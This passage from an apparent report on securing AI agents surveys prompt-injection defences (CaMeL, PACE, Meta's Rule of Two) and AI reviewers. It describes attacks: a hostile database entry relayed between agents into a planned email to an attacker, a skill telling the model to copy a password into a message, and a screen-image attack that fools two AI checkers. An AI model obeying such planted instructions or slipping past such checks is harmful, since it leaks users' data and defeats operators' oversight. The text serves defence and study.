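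This protection reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's results on the AgentDojo benchmark. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one attack in 963 succeeded, and the agent completed 62.5 to 81.4 per cent of tasks, depending on the kind of work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 1.4 per cent of travel tasks and about half of the others. In a separate test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own defence completed 59 but let a few attacks through. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, partly because it has to rewrite programs that fail.

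Some of these results leave out the fifth step. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completes half as many banking tasks when its policy checks are on. They also found gaps in the labelling. For example, CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a program changes it because of a secret, but not when the program leaves it unchanged for the same reason. The unchanged value can then reveal information such as whether a bank balance is above a certain amount.

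### When the system around CaMeL changes

Connecting two agents can break CaMeL's guarantee even if each agent uses it correctly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague on Slack. A hostile database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents treated the entry as untrusted data, but the coordinator included it in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and planned an additional email to the attacker.

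The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix, so the flaw mattered in few scenarios. The tests also ran without policy checks, which might have stopped the email. But an operator who relied on the guarantee would have lost it by connecting two approved agents.

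Tool descriptions are another limit, because Peters-Gill and colleagues count them among the trusted information the privileged model uses to plan. A supplier who rewrites a description can influence the plan directly, so the operator still has to pin descriptions.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no review before use can fully replace a check at the moment of action. Its example is a skill for sending email, with code and written instructions. A safe version tells the model to fill in a fixed template, while a malicious version tells it to copy a password into the message. The code is the same in both, so a reviewer who examines only the code must reach the same verdict on each. Li and colleagues prove that if a review can't tell a safe version from a leaking one, its approval can't justify removing the check on what the skill sends. A review that can tell them apart is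 still useful.

The PACE system intercepts each tool call just before it runs, traces where its contents came from, and compares its effects with what the user's request authorised. PACE was tested on AgentDojo with three models. The table gives the success rate of the most effective kind of attack, followed by the share of tasks completed, both in per cent.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
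|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0 / 62.6 | 0.3 / 35.1 | 0.0 / 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8 / 75.7 | 28.1 / 60.0 | 5.1 / 75.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0 / 73.8 | 36.1 / 57.0 | 8.1 / 72.1 |

Two of the CaMeL attack rates are much higher than the near-zero results in the other tests. Li and colleagues adapted a rival system to their own setup, which may explain part of the difference.

PACE reduced useful work only slightly, and most of its security gain came from checking effects against the user's request. However, the tested version can restore calls that the path check has blocked, and the full guarantee covers only a stricter version. PACE also rejects calls to any tool that lacks a description of its effects, so someone must write one for each new tool and check it when the tool changes.

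### A simple rule for choosing what people see

A company also needs a quick way to decide which changes deserve a reviewer's time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers one possible test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
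- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent should not act without supervision, such as human approval, if it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change state or communicate externally. The rule extends the "lethal trifecta", a combination of capabilities that lets an attacker steal private data, to other harmful actions, such as issuing an unwanted refund.

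Meta wrote the rule for designing agents, but a company can also use it to decide which changes people should review, by sending them any change that gives an agent its third property. An agent that does web research in an isolated browser has property A because it reads strangers' pages, and property C because it fills in forms.

| Change | Properties afterwards | Sent to a person? | What the rule overlooks |
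|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second search engine | A, C | No | Little |
| Connect the customer database | A, B, C | Yes | Nothing obvious |
| Replace the model | A, C | No | The new model may be easier to trick |
| Let it post on the company's public forum | A, C | No | A hostile page could make it post |

The last row illustrates the main criticism. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available while defences against injection remain unreliable. But in an online discussion of the same title, posting as simonw, he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent without private data can still do harm if strangers' text can make it act. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

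The rule is also little help once an agent has all three properties. The email assistant already has them, so the rule would not distinguish between adding a calculator and adding a web tool, while a count of theft paths would. Like the lethal trifecta, the rule also misses attacks that memory carries from one session to the next. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design that follows it can still fail if a user confirms an action without thinking.

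### Letting AI do part of the reviewing

At the company He and colleagues studied, AI was reviewing most pull requests by the end of the study period. They measured how often AI reviewed pull requests, but not how many faults it found or how many of its warnings were false. They note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate AI reviewers.

The closest error rates from 2026 come from other tasks. AgentFlow analyses code rather than asking a model for a verdict. About a quarter of the warnings people checked were false alarms, and the program missed some real risks. Uber reports error rates below 2 per cent for a model that guards its customer-facing agents by judging conversations. Neither result indicates how reliably an AI reviewer would notice that a new calendar connector can leak customers' orders.

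An AI reviewer's error rates matter because dangerous changes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are dangerous, and the reviewer flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. People then examine about 59 changes instead of 1,000, and miss one of the 10 dangerous ones. But about five in six warnings are false, and people may start to dismiss them, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some faulty training environments.

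A second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous changes will both miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but still 10 per cent if they have the same blind spots. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes shared failures among models that check what a screen-controlling agent sees. One attack altered the image on the screen and fooled both a checker that read screenshots and one that also used the page's underlying structure, even when they were set to be so sensitive that they raised many false alarms. The experiment didn't involve reviews of changes, but it shows that adding a different kind of checker doesn't ensure independent mistakes.

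An attacker can also write text aimed at the reviewer. Li and colleagues describe *trust inversion*, in which a program decides whether to admit a skill by reading the same attacker-written instructions that the agent will later follow. If the reviewer and the agent use the same model, wording that deceives one may well deceive the other. It is safer to give the reviewer information that the supplier did not write, such as the credentials the skill will hold and a record of its network traffic in a sandbox.

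AI review does not appear to have removed the bottleneck so far. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that it eliminates the difficulties caused by growing volume. In its survey, 89 per cent of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. An AI reviewer that can only add warnings leaves people with at least as much to read. It saves them time only if it can also approve changes on its own, which a company should allow only where fixed limits keep the damage from a mistake small.

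### What people still decide, and when to slow down

People still have to write and maintain the rules behind fixed limits, a burden CaMeL's developers acknowledge. Willison says he has enough trouble thinking through such policies himself, even with two decades of experience in application security. The Rule of Two requires somebody to decide which input is untrustworthy. A customer database may look safe until a reviewer notices that a public web form writes to it.

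If an AI reviewer clears changes, people should check a random sample of them, but this will reveal only frequent mistakes. A random sample of 50 of the 941 changes cleared in the example above has about a 5 per cent chance of including the dangerous one. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

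Holding changes and reviewing them in batches can take less work than trying to review each one faster. Suppose each review takes three days to compare the system with its approved version and repeat the attack tests, plus half a day for each change. Reviewing twenty changes separately takes 20 × 3.5 = 70 days. Reviewing them in four batches of five takes 4 × 3 + 20 × 0.5 = 22 days, and also tests the changes in each batch together. But each change waits longer, and a failed test is harder to trace to the change that caused it. Security fixes should not wait for a batch, and neither should a model upgrade that has proved harder to attack in tests.

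Some changes are not worth the time it takes to review them. If a new connector would save staff two hours a week but take 80 hours to review, the company would need 40 weeks to recover that time, even if the supplier never changed the connector and nothing went wrong.
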